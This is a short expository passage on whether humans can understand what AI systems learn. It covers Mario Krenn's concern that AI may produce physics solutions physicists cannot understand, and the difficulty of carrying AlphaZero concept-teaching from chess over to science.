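Kim wants to teach people at least some of what networks learn, and the need for this may soon be greater in science than in chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects that computers will, probably in the near future, produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything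 from first principles.

More testing wouldn't resolve this worry. London's argument works for a doctor who needs a drug that helps patients, but a physicist with a correct but incomprehensible solution still lacks the understanding Krenn wants from physics. Krenn hopes new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

The method that worked for chess may be hard to transfer to science, which has no obvious equivalent of puzzles that let a learner try a move and immediately compare it with the program's. Scientists also have to explain their methods to one another, but Schut and colleagues found it difficult to put AlphaZero's concepts into words without oversimplifying them.
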